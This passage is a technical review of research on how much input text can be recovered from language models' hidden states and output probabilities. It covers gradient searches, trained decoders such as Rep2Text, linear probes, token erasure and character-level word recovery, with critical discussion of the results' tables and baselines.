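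The last result is also odd because the search found "Mario", "the" and "versus", whose states were hidden, but not "idea", whose state was visible. In trained models, the search found tokens whose states were visible but not those whose states were hidden.

The scale of the random weights may explain this. Badger's configuration leaves that scale at the default of the Hugging Face software library, which draws every weight and embedding component from a distribution with standard deviation s = 0.02, whatever the width. The residual connection therefore contributes components of about 0.02 to each token's own state. On the attention path, the layer first rescales the embedding so that its components are about 1, then multiplies it by two random matrices. Each multiplication changes the typical size by a factor of s√d, so the components end up at about

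s²d = 0.0004 × 4,096 ≈ 1.6 at width 4,096, and 3.3 at width 8,192.

Averaging over seven tokens can reduce these figures by a factor of up to √7, or about 2.6. Even then, the contribution from attention is at least 30 times as large as the token's own embedding at width 4,096, and at least 60 times at width 8,192. The output of an untrained layer of this kind is mostly a mixture of all the tokens, so it is not surprising that a search finds some of the hidden ones.

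Doubling the width also doubles the strength of attention relative to the residual connection. The jump from one in five to four in five may therefore come from this change in balance rather than from the extra room in a wider state. An experiment that varied the width while keeping the balance fixed could separate the two effects.

The contrast between trained and untrained layers is similarly complicated, because Llama-2 70B shares its keys and values among heads and Badger's untrained layer did not. Llama 65B, which has the same width and no sharing, is a fairer comparison. The search failed to find its hidden tokens too, so training does seem to make hidden tokens harder for this search to find. This could be because attention passes on less information, or because the self token comes to dominate each state.

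### Removing the residual connection

Badger removed the operations in a trained Llama's attention module one at a time to find out which ones the search relied on. Without the residual connection around attention, the search recovered no tokens, even with every state visible. In an untrained Llama 7B, the same change altered only one word of the "Mario" reconstruction shown in the first section, turning the second "Mario" into "versus".

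Badger argues that this explains the failure to find hidden tokens. A residual connection carries a token only to its own position, so if the search cannot identify tokens without one, it should fail for tokens at other positions too.

The test does show that the search depends on the residual connection in a trained model. It does not show that attention's output lacks the information. With a causal mask, the first position can attend only to itself, so its attention weight is 1 in every head. Its output from attention is then

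W_O W_V norm(e₁),

where norm(e₁) is the first token's rescaled embedding and W_V and W_O are the matrices that produce the values and the output. In Llama 7B, both are square matrices with 4,096 rows. Different tokens would almost certainly give different outputs, and an investigator could identify the first token by trying the whole vocabulary. If the mask was in place, the search failed at a position where the answer was very likely available. One possible reason is that the matrices shrink some directions much more than others, which makes gradient descent slow.

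The result without training fits the earlier calculation. If the residual connection supplies only a few hundredths of the state, removing it should change very little.

### Does attention transfer too little?

Badger also has a theoretical reason to expect information loss. In the paper on masked mixers, Badger argues that any effective attention operation is not invertible, because it gives some tokens so little weight that changing them does not change the output. But softmax weights are always above zero, so changing a token with little weight usually still changes the output slightly, although rounding may remove the difference.

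Evidence from other methods suggests that trained models do transfer information about earlier tokens. When Nikolaou and colleagues tested prompts that all shared an ending, the last-token states already differed after a single layer, which could only have happened through attention. Zhao and colleagues trained a decoder that recovered about half the tokens of 16-token texts from one last-token state. These results are hard to reconcile with the claim that trained transformers transfer too little information to identify other tokens, at least if the claim covers all layers and all tokens. It may still hold for some tokens in the first layer.

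The experiments also use only about half a dozen short prompts, mostly once per model, and report no averages. Nearly all of them look at the first layer, where attention has had only one chance to move information about a token to other positions. Later layers could strengthen a faint trace of the token or copy it to more positions, but the search worked worst in those layers.

Hiding the first token also complicates the test. In many trained models, attention heads beyond the first few layers put much of their weight on the first position whatever token is there, but that position's value vector is small. The first token may therefore pass on unusually little information about its identity. This cannot fully explain the failure to recover it, because the search also failed to find the second and third tokens in the longer 7B prompt. Hiding a single token in the middle of a text would be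 a better test.

Badger rounded the weights of at least the 7B and 13B models to 8 bits. Since Nikolaou and colleagues found no collisions at that precision, rounding is unlikely to have erased the hidden tokens completely. But it could have blurred a weak signal and made the gradients less reliable.

Badger concedes that a different inversion method might give different results. The tests also provide little evidence about the effect of model size, because a method that fails on every model from 7 to 70 billion parameters cannot show whether the larger ones transfer more.

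### Trying every token

A much simpler test is possible for a single hidden token. The investigator knows the original text, so they can keep every visible token at its true value and try each vocabulary entry in the hidden position. For Llama 7B, this takes 32,000 runs of one layer each. If only the true token reproduces the later states, those states identify it. The distance to the closest wrong token, compared with the size of rounding errors, would show how clearly they do so. Repeating the test across model sizes would provide the comparison that the gradient search could not.

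Recovery is harder for an attacker who does not know the text. If only the first state is hidden, the second state depends on two unknown tokens, so there are 32,000², or about a billion, pairs to try.

Thomas, Zahran and colleagues (2025), in *Cascade*, work out the cost for longer gaps. They propose a privacy system that divides the positions of a prompt among several computers, so that none has enough states to reconstruct it. Suppose one computer has the states at positions 3, 5 and 10 of a 12-token prompt. It must guess the first three tokens together, then the next two, then the next five. With a vocabulary of size V, this takes up to

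V³ + V² + V⁵

runs of the model. Tokens 11 and 12 affect none of its states, so it can only guess them from context. The longest gap accounts for almost all of the cost. Gemma-2-2B has a vocabulary of 256,000, so V⁵ is about 10²⁷. Thomas and colleagues treat even V³ as out of reach for a realistic attacker.

Exhaustive search is therefore no remedy when only the last-token state is visible. If ten GPT-2 tokens are unknown, there are

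50,257¹⁰ ≈ 10⁴⁷

candidates. At a billion trials a second, testing them all would take about 3 × 10³⁰ years. Knowledge of English helps, but not enough: with only 100 plausible tokens at each position, there would still be 10²⁰ candidates, or about 3,000 years of work.

A trained decoder avoids the search by learning to predict the missing tokens from the visible states. Thomas and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma-2-2B to do this with first-layer states from the same model. They measured the results with ROUGE-L, which is based on the longest series of words that two texts share in the same order, allowing for gaps:

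| Arrangement of visible positions | 1 in 4 visible | 1 in 8 visible | 1 in 12 visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single positions | 0.70 | 0.47 | 0.35 |
| Blocks of 4 | 0.43 | 0.29 | 0.23 |
| Blocks of 8 | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.19 |

With every fourth position visible, the decoder reached a ROUGE-L of 0.70. Even if that score includes the visible tokens and the decoder got them all right, it must also have recovered about 60% of the hidden ones.

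Some of these successes must have been guesses from context, which are easier when the gaps are short. Thomas and colleagues tested guessing from the visible tokens alone, but with a different model, ModernBERT, so the difference between the two sets of scores doesn't measure how much the decoder learned about the hidden tokens from the states.

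## Reading a text from one hidden state with a trained decoder

When only a text's last-token state is available, searching for the text is impractical, but a trained decoder can often recover part of it. To build the decoder, an investigator runs a frozen language model on many texts, saves the last-token state from each, and trains a second network to reconstruct each text from its state. The investigator then tests the decoder on texts outside its training data.

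If the decoder reproduces words it could not have guessed, the state must contain information about them. A failure may be due to the decoder rather than the state, so a decoder's score is a lower limit on what the state contains.

### Prompts recovered from next-token probabilities

The method grew out of *Language Model Inversion* (Morris, Zhao and colleagues, 2023), which asked whether someone who sees only a model's next-token probabilities can work out a hidden prompt. Those probabilities depend only on the final layer's last-token state, so any information they contain about the prompt must also be in that state.

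The probabilities also preserve most of what is in the final state. Their logarithms are a linear function of that state, apart from a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1, so Llama-2 7B's 32,000 log probabilities depend on only 4,096 numbers. Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues (2025), in *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions*, used this to compress the probabilities without loss, which let their decoder read several generation steps at once. A decoder trained on 16 steps scored 5 to 27 points higher when given 32.

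Morris and colleagues first checked that early words still affect a model's next-token probabilities much later in the text. They replaced one word in the first sentence of 100 Wikipedia passages with a synonym and compared Llama-2 7B's probabilities before and after. Far from the changed word, the probabilities of the likely tokens were almost the same again, but many of the bits used to store the probabilities still differed. Much of the difference was in the probabilities of very unlikely tokens, which hardly affect what the model writes.

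They trained T5-base, a language model with 222 million parameters, as the decoder on 2.3 million instructions, most about 20 words long. On new prompts from the same collection, it recovered 27% exactly, with a token F1 of 78 out of 100. On questions people had written for a chatbot, exact match fell to 6% and F1 to 56. A decoder given the text of the chat model's responses instead of the probabilities never recovered a prompt exactly. *PTP* (2026) also works from the response text, generating the prompt backwards, but it looks for any prompt that would lead to the same response, which is easier than finding the original.

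The decoder recovered the general form of a prompt much better than it recovered names. In prompts with invented personal details, it recovered 87% of countries but only 1% of surnames. It reconstructed a question about John Steinbeck's *Of Mice and Men* as one about J.D. Salinger's *The Catcher in the Rye*.

The decoder's design can greatly affect how much text it recovers. In a smaller experiment by Morris and colleagues, with prompts of up to 16 tokens, a decoder that split the list of log probabilities into pieces and read each piece as a separate input vector had a token F1 of 60. When they compressed the list into a smaller vector first, F1 fell to 16. The language model and its states were the same, so testing only the second design would have led to a large underestimate of what the states contain.

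### How Rep2Text reads a hidden state

Zhao and colleagues applied the idea directly to hidden states, which allowed them to examine any layer. In Rep2Text, the decoder is an ordinary language model that stays frozen. The only part they train is an adapter, which turns one state h into k vectors that the decoder receives in place of token embeddings:

x_i = LN(W_s h + g_i m_i(h)), for i from 1 to k.

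LN is layer normalisation. W_s h is the hidden state, resized to match the decoder's width if the two differ. A small two-layer network produces the vectors m_i(h), and the trained number g_i sets how much each one contributes. The decoder takes the k vectors and an instruction to reproduce the text, then generates its reconstruction one token at a time. For 16-token texts, recovery improved as k rose to 16 and got worse at k = 32.

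The training data were 640,000 passages cut at random from Wikipedia articles, and the test used 1,000 others. These are the results for 16-token passages with Llama-3.1-8B as the decoder, at the layer of each target model with the highest ROUGE-1:

| Target model | Width | Layer | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | Entity score | Topic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 3,072 | 26 of 28 | 0.64 | 0.42 | 0.64 | 0.86 |
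| Mistral 7B | 4,096 | 15 of 32 | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.92 |
| Llama 8B | 4,096 | 10 of 32 | 0.48 | 0.28 | 0.74 | 0.91 |
| Llama 3B | 3,072 | 9 of 28 | 0.46 | 0.25 | 0.72 | 0.89 |

ROUGE-2 counts shared pairs of neighbouring words. Another language model, GPT-4.1-mini, assigns the entity and topic scores by rating how well the reconstruction preserves the people, places and subject of the original.

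The decoder recovers about half the words, as measured by ROUGE-1. It tends to reproduce the pattern of a text but get details wrong. For example, when a passage began "List of shipwrecks in September 1842", the decoder gave the date as "January 1840". Słowikowski and Majewski's search for self tokens, by contrast, made frequent errors in common words and almost none in names. A decoder can guess common words from the words around them, but it can get an unfamiliar name only from the hidden state.

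The entity score is too lenient to detect this. The decoder reconstructed a passage about people called Rob James as one about people called Mark Jones, and the rating model gave it the maximum entity score.

Width does not explain how the target models rank on ROUGE-1. Gemma 7B scores highest and Llama 3B lowest, though they have the same width, and Mistral 7B does better than Llama 8B, which is equally wide. Gemma's lead depends on the layer and the measure. At layer 10 its ROUGE-1 is 0.51, just below Mistral's 0.52, and even at its best layer it has the lowest entity and topic scores of the four models.

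### How much the decoder could have guessed

Wikipedia is full of stock phrases, so a decoder might get many words right without using the hidden state. Zhao and colleagues also trained an adapter on mismatched states and texts, from which it could learn what Wikipedia passages are generally like but nothing about any particular passage. With Mistral 7B as the target, its token F1 was 0.09, compared with 0.48 for an adapter trained on correctly matched pairs.

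The same control gives an estimate of usable information, which Xu and colleagues define as a predictor's loss without the state minus its loss with it. The training loss was 3.08 per token with the wrong states and 1.33 with the right ones. If these losses are in nats, as is usual, the difference is 1.75 nats, or 2.5 bits, per token. The decoder sees the correct earlier tokens during training, so the differences can be summed over the text, which gives about 40 bits for 16 tokens. The counting bound for a state of this width is 65,536 bits.

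However, the control does not rule out guesses based on partial information from the state. One 64-token passage was the opening of the article on the film *Rush Hour 2*, and the decoder reproduced most of it, including the director and the screenwriter. If the decoder learned about the film in training, it needs little more than the title from the state. So even when a decoder recovers half the words of a text, the state may hold fewer.

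Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, found that when decoders answer questions about a hidden state, the answers often reflect knowledge stored in the decoder rather than in the model under study.

### Longer texts and later layers

Zhao and colleagues trained a separate adapter for each text length, with the same model as target and decoder. They used Llama 8B for texts of up to 64 tokens and Llama 3B for the longest ones:

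| Tokens | Model | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | BERTScore | Topic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | Llama 8B | 0.62 | 0.42 | 0.83 | 0.93 |
| 16 | Llama 8B | 0.48 | 0.28 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| 32 | Llama 8B | 0.40 | 0.18 | 0.72 | 0.86 |
| 64 | Llama 8B | 0.36 | 0.13 | 0.68 | 0.82 |
| 128 | Llama 3B | 0.30 | 0.08 | 0.63 | 0.72 |
| 256 | Llama 3B | 0.30 | 0.07 | 0.63 | 0.68 |

BERTScore compares the meanings of two texts using another language model's vectors for their words. Meaning is lost more slowly than wording, but BERTScore exaggerates the difference, since even the adapter trained on mismatched pairs scored 0.40.

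ROUGE-1 has a similar problem with long texts. Any two long English passages share many words such as "the" and "of", which is probably why ROUGE-1 stops falling at 0.30 while ROUGE-2 drops close to zero.

Recovery also varies with depth. In Llama 8B, ROUGE-1 was 0.48 at layers 10 and 15 and 0.40 at layer 30. Recovery also declined in the later layers of Llama 3B and Mistral 7B, but in Gemma 7B it was best near the final layer.

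### Larger decoders

If a more capable reader could find more in the same state, a larger decoder should do better. Zhao and colleagues tested this with the layer-10 states of Mistral 7B and five frozen decoders:

| Decoder | ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|
| Llama 3B | 0.52 |
| Llama 8B | 0.52 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.48 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.47 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.51 |

The 72-billion-parameter decoder did no better than the 3-billion-parameter one. Even T5-base, trained in full on the same Wikipedia data, came close to the 14-billion-parameter Qwen on 32-token passages, with a ROUGE-1 of 0.38 compared with 0.41. On summaries of clinical notes, which were unlike the Wikipedia training data, T5 scored only 0.14, while the frozen Qwen scored 0.37.

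Decoder size seems to matter more when the decoder itself is trained. Morris and colleagues raised token F1 from 60 to 68 by increasing the decoder from 60 million to 738 million parameters. In *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) trained decoders together with their adapters on states from Llama 8B. The decoders' scores rose steadily as their size increased from 0.6 billion to 24 billion parameters.

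But a larger decoder does not always do better, even after training. Li and colleagues trained T5-base and Llama 8B to reconstruct texts from single Llama 8B states, then had a language model answer questions from the reconstructions. The model correctly answered 44% of questions about a country's currency from T5's reconstructions and 23% from Llama's. When the Llama decoder was given the states at all positions instead of one, accuracy rose to 82%.

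### Badger's measurements of final-layer states

In *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language*, Badger concludes that causal language models retain "not very much" information about their input. The experiments use the last token's hidden state after the final layer. A trained projection spreads that state over every position in the text, and a trained decoder, usually of the same size and design as the model under study, predicts the token at each position.

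Badger tested three released models on web text. Two are causal, Qwen3 0.6B and a Llama model with 1 billion parameters. The third, BERT large, is an older model that learned to fill in missing words and whose attention runs in both directions. The figures are token accuracies, with the number of correct tokens per text in brackets:

| Model | 16 tokens | 64 tokens | 256 tokens | 512 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
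| BERT large | 40.2% (6.4) | 11.6% (7.4) | 6.6% (16.9) | 6.0% (30.5) |
| Llama 1B | 34.8% (5.6) | 11.2% (7.2) | 6.0% (15.4) | 5.3% (27.1) |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 35.7% (5.7) | 12.7% (8.1) | 6.6% (16.9) | 5.6% (28.7) |

The number of correct tokens rises with length, but so does the number that a decoder would get right by guessing. Badger's experiments with small models suggest that guessing gets about 24 tokens right in a 512-token text. Decoders identified 4.67% of the tokens both from the states of a transformer with random weights and from those of an untrained masked mixer. One would expect the two figures to match exactly if both decoders gave the most common token at every position.

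Subtracting 4.67% at every length leaves these numbers of tokens per text:

| Model | 16 tokens | 64 tokens | 256 tokens | 512 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT large | 5.7 | 4.4 | 4.9 | 6.6 |
| Llama 1B | 4.8 | 4.2 | 3.4 | 3.2 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 5.0 | 5.1 | 5.0 | 4.8 |

By this estimate, the decoders read roughly three to seven tokens from a state, however long the text was. These might be the last few tokens of the text, and a breakdown of accuracy by position would show whether they are.

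The estimate is reliable for short texts but not for long ones. At 16 tokens, guessing accounts for less than one correct token. At 512 tokens, it accounts for most of the correct tokens, and if the floor were slightly higher, at 5.3%, it would account for all of Llama's. The true floor for these models is unknown because the untrained encoders mostly used a vocabulary of about 8,000 tokens, while BERT has about 30,000, Llama 128,000 and Qwen3 150,000. The most common token's share of a text differs between tokenizers.

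The decoders for long texts also had fewer examples to learn from. Badger kept the number of tokens in each training step constant, so a step contained 2,048 texts of 16 tokens but only 64 texts of 512 tokens. Some of the decline with length may therefore be due to weaker training, although in the tests on small models the loss levelled off and more samples helped little.

In those small models, learning to predict the next token barely improved accuracy. It rose from 4.67% to 5.01% in the transformer, which is fewer than two extra tokens in a text of 512. Further training to match search queries with documents brought it to 5.29%. The decoders could read much more from encoders trained specifically to store their input, so the method can produce higher scores.

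### The entropy ratio and its baseline

Badger's other measure is the entropy ratio,

H_r = 1 − (decoder's loss) / (loss of a uniform guess).

A uniform guess gives every entry in the vocabulary the same probability, so its loss is log V. The ratio is 1 if the decoder predicts every token with certainty and 0 if it does no better than a uniform guess. Badger treats the ratio as the fraction of the input's information that the state contains, and uses it to compare models with different tokenizers.

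But a decoder can beat a uniform guess without reading the state. Suppose a vocabulary has four tokens, which make up ½, ¼, ⅛ and ⅛ of all text. A uniform guess has a loss of 2 bits per token. A decoder that predicts from these frequencies alone has a loss of 1.75 bits, for an entropy ratio of 0.125. If we add four tokens that never occur, the loss of a uniform guess rises to 3 bits, while the decoder's stays at 1.75. The decoder's entropy ratio rises to 0.42, although it still uses no information about the input.

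Badger's results show both effects at 512 tokens:

| Encoder | Entropy ratio | Token accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Small transformer, untrained | 0.26 | 4.67% |
| Small transformer, trained on next tokens | 0.31 | 5.01% |
| Small masked mixer, untrained | 0.34 | 4.67% |
| Small masked mixer, trained on next tokens | 0.36 | 5.48% |
| BERT large | 0.38 | 5.96% |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 0.40 | 5.61% |
| Llama 1B | 0.42 | 5.30% |

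Taken literally, the ratio would mean that an untrained transformer's last state contains a quarter of the information in a 512-token text. The released models score higher, which Badger describes as a modest increase, but their larger vocabularies would raise the ratio even if their states contained no more information. Of the three released models, BERT has the smallest vocabulary and the lowest ratio, but the highest token accuracy.

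The ratio can also count the same information many times. If a state encodes only that a text is about football, the decoder can raise the probability of football words at all 512 positions, which lowers its loss at each one.

An untrained encoder is also an imperfect control, because its states almost certainly differ between texts and so contain information about them. Some of the 0.26 or 0.34 may come from that information. Training the decoder on mismatched pairs, as Zhao and colleagues did, would give a cleaner baseline for each tokenizer and text length.

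### Reconciling the two studies

On 16-token texts, the studies' results differ less than their conclusions suggest. Zhao and colleagues recovered about half the words, and Badger recovered 35% to 40% of the tokens.

Part of the gap comes from the measures, because ROUGE-1 gives credit for words in the wrong position and token accuracy does not. In a Wikipedia list of actors, the only name Rep2Text recovered was "Felicia Chin", and it came two words too early. The reconstruction has a ROUGE-1 of 0.25, but its token accuracy would be 0.

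The choice of layer may account for more of the difference, since Badger used only the final layer. Rep2Text's ROUGE-1 near the top of the two Llama models was 0.38 and 0.40, about the same as Badger's accuracies. This explanation is uncertain, though, because the trained decoders in *Faithful Activation Verbalization* did best on the last layer they tested in Llama 8B.

The type of text has an even larger effect. When Badger replaced general web text with pages about mathematics, BERT's accuracy on 16-token texts rose from 40% to 72%. Wikipedia passages are probably also easier than general web text because they have standard openings and lists.

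Finally, Rep2Text's decoder was pretrained on a large amount of text, and it uses the words it has already generated to help predict the next one. Badger's decoder predicts the tokens from the hidden state alone, so it cannot use earlier output to complete a familiar phrase.

On texts of 256 tokens, neither decoder recovers much of the exact wording. Rep2Text's ROUGE-2 is only 0.07, and Badger's token accuracy is 6% to 7%. Rep2Text scores higher on ROUGE-1, at 0.30, and recovers the general topic, which token accuracy doesn't measure.

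### Whether larger models are easier to read

The best-controlled comparison of sizes is also the oldest. Morris and colleagues trained the same 60-million-parameter decoder on the next-token probabilities of four GPT-2 models, which share a vocabulary and training data:

| GPT-2 parameters | Width | Token F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 117 million | 768 | 60.1 |
| 355 million | 1,024 | 59.8 |
| 774 million | 1,280 | 60.2 |
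| 1,558 million | 1,600 | 60.0 |

Increasing the model's parameters thirteenfold and doubling its width had no measurable effect on how well the decoder recovered prompts of up to 16 tokens. The decoder may have been too small to show a difference, since larger decoders recovered more from the 117-million-parameter model. But the result is hard to reconcile with a large advantage for larger models.

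Rep2Text's results for two Llama models suggest that the larger model has a small advantage at most. Llama 8B scored 0.48 and Llama 3B scored 0.46. With 1,000 test passages, each average has a standard error of about 0.007, so the gap is only about twice its own standard error. The gap is also much smaller than the one between Llama 8B and Mistral 7B, which are close in size.

In 2026, researchers extended these tests to larger target models, mostly by asking questions about the input instead of counting recovered tokens. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026) covers targets from 4 billion to 34 billion parameters, the largest being Yi-1.5-34B. The same 4-billion-parameter decoder produced answers with an average ROUGE-L of 0.25 for states from Qwen3 4B and 0.27 for states from Llama 8B.

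*Faithful Activation Verbalization* compares Llama 8B with Mistral Small, which has 24 billion parameters and a width of 5,120. Its decoders reconstruct texts of up to 64 tokens from one last-token state. A separate model then answers one question about the main point and one about a detail, using only the reconstruction, and a judge scores the answers from 0 to 1:

| Decoder | Llama 8B target | Mistral 24B target |
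|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 0.35 | 0.33 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.39 | 0.41 |
| Qwen3 4B, after preference training | 0.62 | 0.64 |

The larger target model did slightly worse with one decoder and slightly better with the other. Preference training, which teaches a decoder to favour its better reconstructions over its worse ones, had a much larger effect than tripling the size of the target. It raised the decoder's score on Llama 8B from 0.39 to 0.62 without any change to the hidden states. Some of that gain may be specific to the test, because the model that judged the answers had also chosen the preferred reconstructions during training. The outputs also became longer, and about a third were highly repetitive.

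## Measurements across layers and model families

When a trained decoder gets a word wrong, it is hard to tell where in the model that word became unreadable. A probe is a much smaller decoder that predicts one thing from one hidden state, such as which token came just before it. Probes take little compute to train, so researchers can fit a separate one at every layer and see where a token can still be recovered.

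### How a linear probe can mislead

Most studies use a linear probe. As *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) defines it, this is a classifier that computes

logits = Wh + b,

where h is the hidden state, and training sets W and b. The logits are scores, one for each possible answer, and the probe picks the answer with the highest score.

A linear probe can miss information that a state contains. Suppose the state is a single number h. Token a gives −1 or 1, depending on the context, and token b always gives 0. The state identifies the token, but no linear probe can get all three cases right. The score for b minus the score for a is a straight-line function of h, so its value at 0 is the average of its values at −1 and 1. If a scores higher than b at −1 and 1, it also scores higher at 0, where the correct token is b. A probe that first squares h can get all three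 right.

A probe can also succeed by learning the task itself instead of reading the answer from the hidden state. Researchers keep probes simple to limit this, as *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) explains, but even a linear probe can learn which tokens tend to occur together. For example, a probe trained to name the preceding token can answer "New" when the current token is "York", even if the state contains no trace of "New". The embedding layer provides a baseline for such guesses because no attention has taken place there, so a probe can only guess the preceding token from the current one.

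### Token identity at the ends of words

In *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (2024), Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues trained linear probes on the embeddings and every layer of Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B. At each layer, separate probes predicted the current token, each of the three tokens before it, and the next token. They trained the probes on 428,000 tokens of text from the Pile.

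On new text from the same collection, the probes for Llama-2-7B gradually got worse at naming the current and preceding tokens in deeper layers, and better at naming the next one. The decline was much sharper at the last token of a name or word that spans several tokens, such as "Wars" in "Star Wars" or "astern" in "northeastern", which Llama-2's tokenizer splits into "n", "ort", "he" and "astern". At these positions, both the current and preceding tokens became much harder to read by around layer 10. Accuracy declined much less at the first and middle tokens of names. When a name was only one token long, the probes could still identify the token before it almost every time.

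Feucht and colleagues call this effect erasure. They suggest that the model gathers the pieces of a word at its last token and replaces them with a representation of the whole word. They also considered whether the probes' training data contained too few names. In that case, accuracy should also have collapsed at the first and middle tokens of names, but it did not. Most of the test sequences, whether from names or not, had never appeared in the probes' training text.

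These checks don't rule out that the ends of words store the current token along different directions from other positions. Each layer had a single probe for all positions. That probe would then fail at word endings, but a second linear probe trained only on them might succeed. Other methods suggest that much of the information survives. SIPIT recovered every token in its tests on Llama-3.1-8B, and the classifier trained by Luo and colleagues identified over 90% of self tokens across the layers of several models. "Erasure" therefore means that these probes could not recover the token, though the states may still have determined it.

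The probes also had little training data for their size. For Llama-3-8B, a probe needs about 525 million weights to connect 4,096 components to 128,256 vocabulary entries, and the training text averaged three examples per entry.

Feucht and colleagues turned the drop in accuracy into a score for finding sequences that a model treats as units. On Wikipedia text, 45% of the sequences found in Llama-2-7B were multi-token words or names, compared with 5% in Llama-3-8B. Many of the other sequences in Llama-3-8B were longer phrases, such as "gold medalists". They tested no larger models, so the study provides no evidence about model size.

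### A dip in the middle layers

*On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (Rizwan, Haider and colleagues, 2026) uses a probe that needs fewer weights, about 17 million at width 4,096. The probe converts a state into a vector of the same width and compares that vector's direction with every row of the model's embedding matrix. It can also identify a token that never appeared in its training text, because that token has a row in the matrix.

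They applied it to Llama 3.2, Gemma 3 and two text-embedding models. The self token was easy to read in the early layers and hardest to read around the middle. It then became somewhat easier to read, but harder again near the end. Rep2Text's decoder, which reads mostly non-self tokens, did best at layers 10 and 15 of Llama 8B's 32 layers. Middle layers may therefore make the surrounding text easier to read and the self token harder to read, though the two studies used different models and reading methods.

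A second experiment by Rizwan and colleagues shows why weak probe results should be interpreted cautiously. They compared the states for a sentence, a paraphrase, and a distractor that reused most of the sentence's words with a different meaning. For "The dog chased the cat", a paraphrase might be "The dog ran after the cat" and a distractor "The cat chased the dog". The sentence's state should be closer to the paraphrase's than to the distractor's. Models failed this test most often in the same middle layers where the linear probe did poorly at identifying tokens. The words in a sentence still strongly affected its state in those layers, even though the probe could not identify them reliably.

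### How pieces of a word come together

The erasure result fits other evidence that models assemble a word at its last token. *From Tokens to Words* (2025) reports that this happens mainly in the early and middle layers, and that it also works with typos and unusual splits, such as "cats" divided into "ca" and "ts".

In *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*, Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025) found part of the mechanism in GPT-2's weights without running the model on any text. They split each first-layer attention score into terms that depend on the tokens and terms that depend on their positions. For one attention head, they fixed the current token as "iens" and calculated the token term for all 50,257 possible earlier tokens. The two highest scores belonged to "sap" and "Al", which begin "sapiens" and "Aliens". The position terms favoured nearby tokens, so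 the head attends most to tokens that are both related and close.

This head's high scores also generally match pairs that are common in real text. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect match, the head scored 0.88. Some of the other eleven heads in the layer scored below 0.5, so a few specialised heads seem to do this job.

Information about earlier text may also collect at tokens with little meaning of their own. In *LLM-Microscope*, Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025) report that punctuation and words such as "the" carry a surprising amount of context, and that removing them lowers models' performance on two benchmarks. This drop is only indirect evidence, because removing these tokens also makes the text less natural.

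### Rebuilding words from single characters

A more direct test of transfer between positions is to break every word into characters. In *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave models questions split this way, so that "gas" became three tokens, "g", "a" and "s". The models had learned from ordinary tokens and received no further training.

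The test for recovering the original word multiplies the state at each character by the model's own input embedding matrix, which gives a score for every vocabulary entry. It then pools the five highest-scoring entries at each position across the text. The recovery score is the share of the text's distinct ordinary tokens that appear in the pool. If the text is "natural gas" and the pool contains "gas" but not "natural", the score is 50%. The method involves no training, so it cannot learn the task as a probe might.

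These are the highest scores at any layer, across four sets of multiple-choice questions:

| Model | Recovery score |
|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 96% to 97% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 56% to 71% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 51% to 55% |

The state at "s" initially contains only the embedding of "s" and perhaps its position. If "gas" later ranks among the state's top five of more than 100,000 vocabulary entries, attention must have brought in information from earlier positions. Such a ranking is much stronger evidence for transfer between positions than Badger's failed searches are against it.

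Pooling could inflate the scores, because a word counts even if it appears at an unrelated position. A state that predicts the next word might score highly for that word, especially in models like Gemma 2 that use the same matrix for input and output. Yang and colleagues therefore repeated the test, counting a word only if it appeared at one of its own characters. The scores fell slightly, but the ranking of the models and the pattern across layers stayed the same.

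They also blocked attention between characters of the same word in the first five layers, which lowered recovery in all three models. In one example, they blocked it only within "France" in the question "What is the capital of France?" The probability of "Paris" fell from 0.9998 to 0.18, with "Rome" at 0.17 and "Berlin" at 0.12. The predictions still reflected that the question asked for a capital city, but no longer clearly reflected which country it was about.

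Longer words were generally harder to recover:

| Model | 2 characters | 3 characters | 4 characters | 5 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 83% | 90% | 91% | 82% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 89% | 83% | 75% | 72% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 86% | 76% | 63% | 39% |

Attention has to combine more positions for a longer word, which may explain the decline. Gemma's overall scores are higher than its score in any of these groups, so the two tables may use different texts or criteria.

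### Larger models rebuild words earlier

Word recovery did increase with model size within two families. In the early layers, it rose from the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to the 3-billion and 7-billion ones, and from the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model to the 9-billion one. Larger models also coped better with questions split into characters. These are the results on a set of easy science questions:

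| Model | Accuracy with ordinary tokens | Change with single characters |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 89.6% | −24.5 points |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 92.3% | −6.7 points |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 95.6% | −2.3 points |
| Gemma 2 2B | 87.0% | −33.7 points |
| Gemma 2 9B | 96.8% | −3.5 points |
| Mistral 7B | 83.5% | −58.4 points |

The trend does not hold across model families. Mistral 7B's recovery was similar to Qwen2.5 7B's, but its accuracy fell 25 times as much. Llama 3.2 3B recovered more words than Qwen2.5 7B, yet its accuracy fell by 35.8 points.

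Yang and colleagues also tested whether the models use the recovered words. At the characters of each word, they removed the part of the state that lies along that word's output embedding. This greatly reduced accuracy when done from an early layer onwards, but had little effect when done only in late layers. In Llama 3.2 3B, the early layers recovered only about a quarter of the words, but those words mattered most for the answer.

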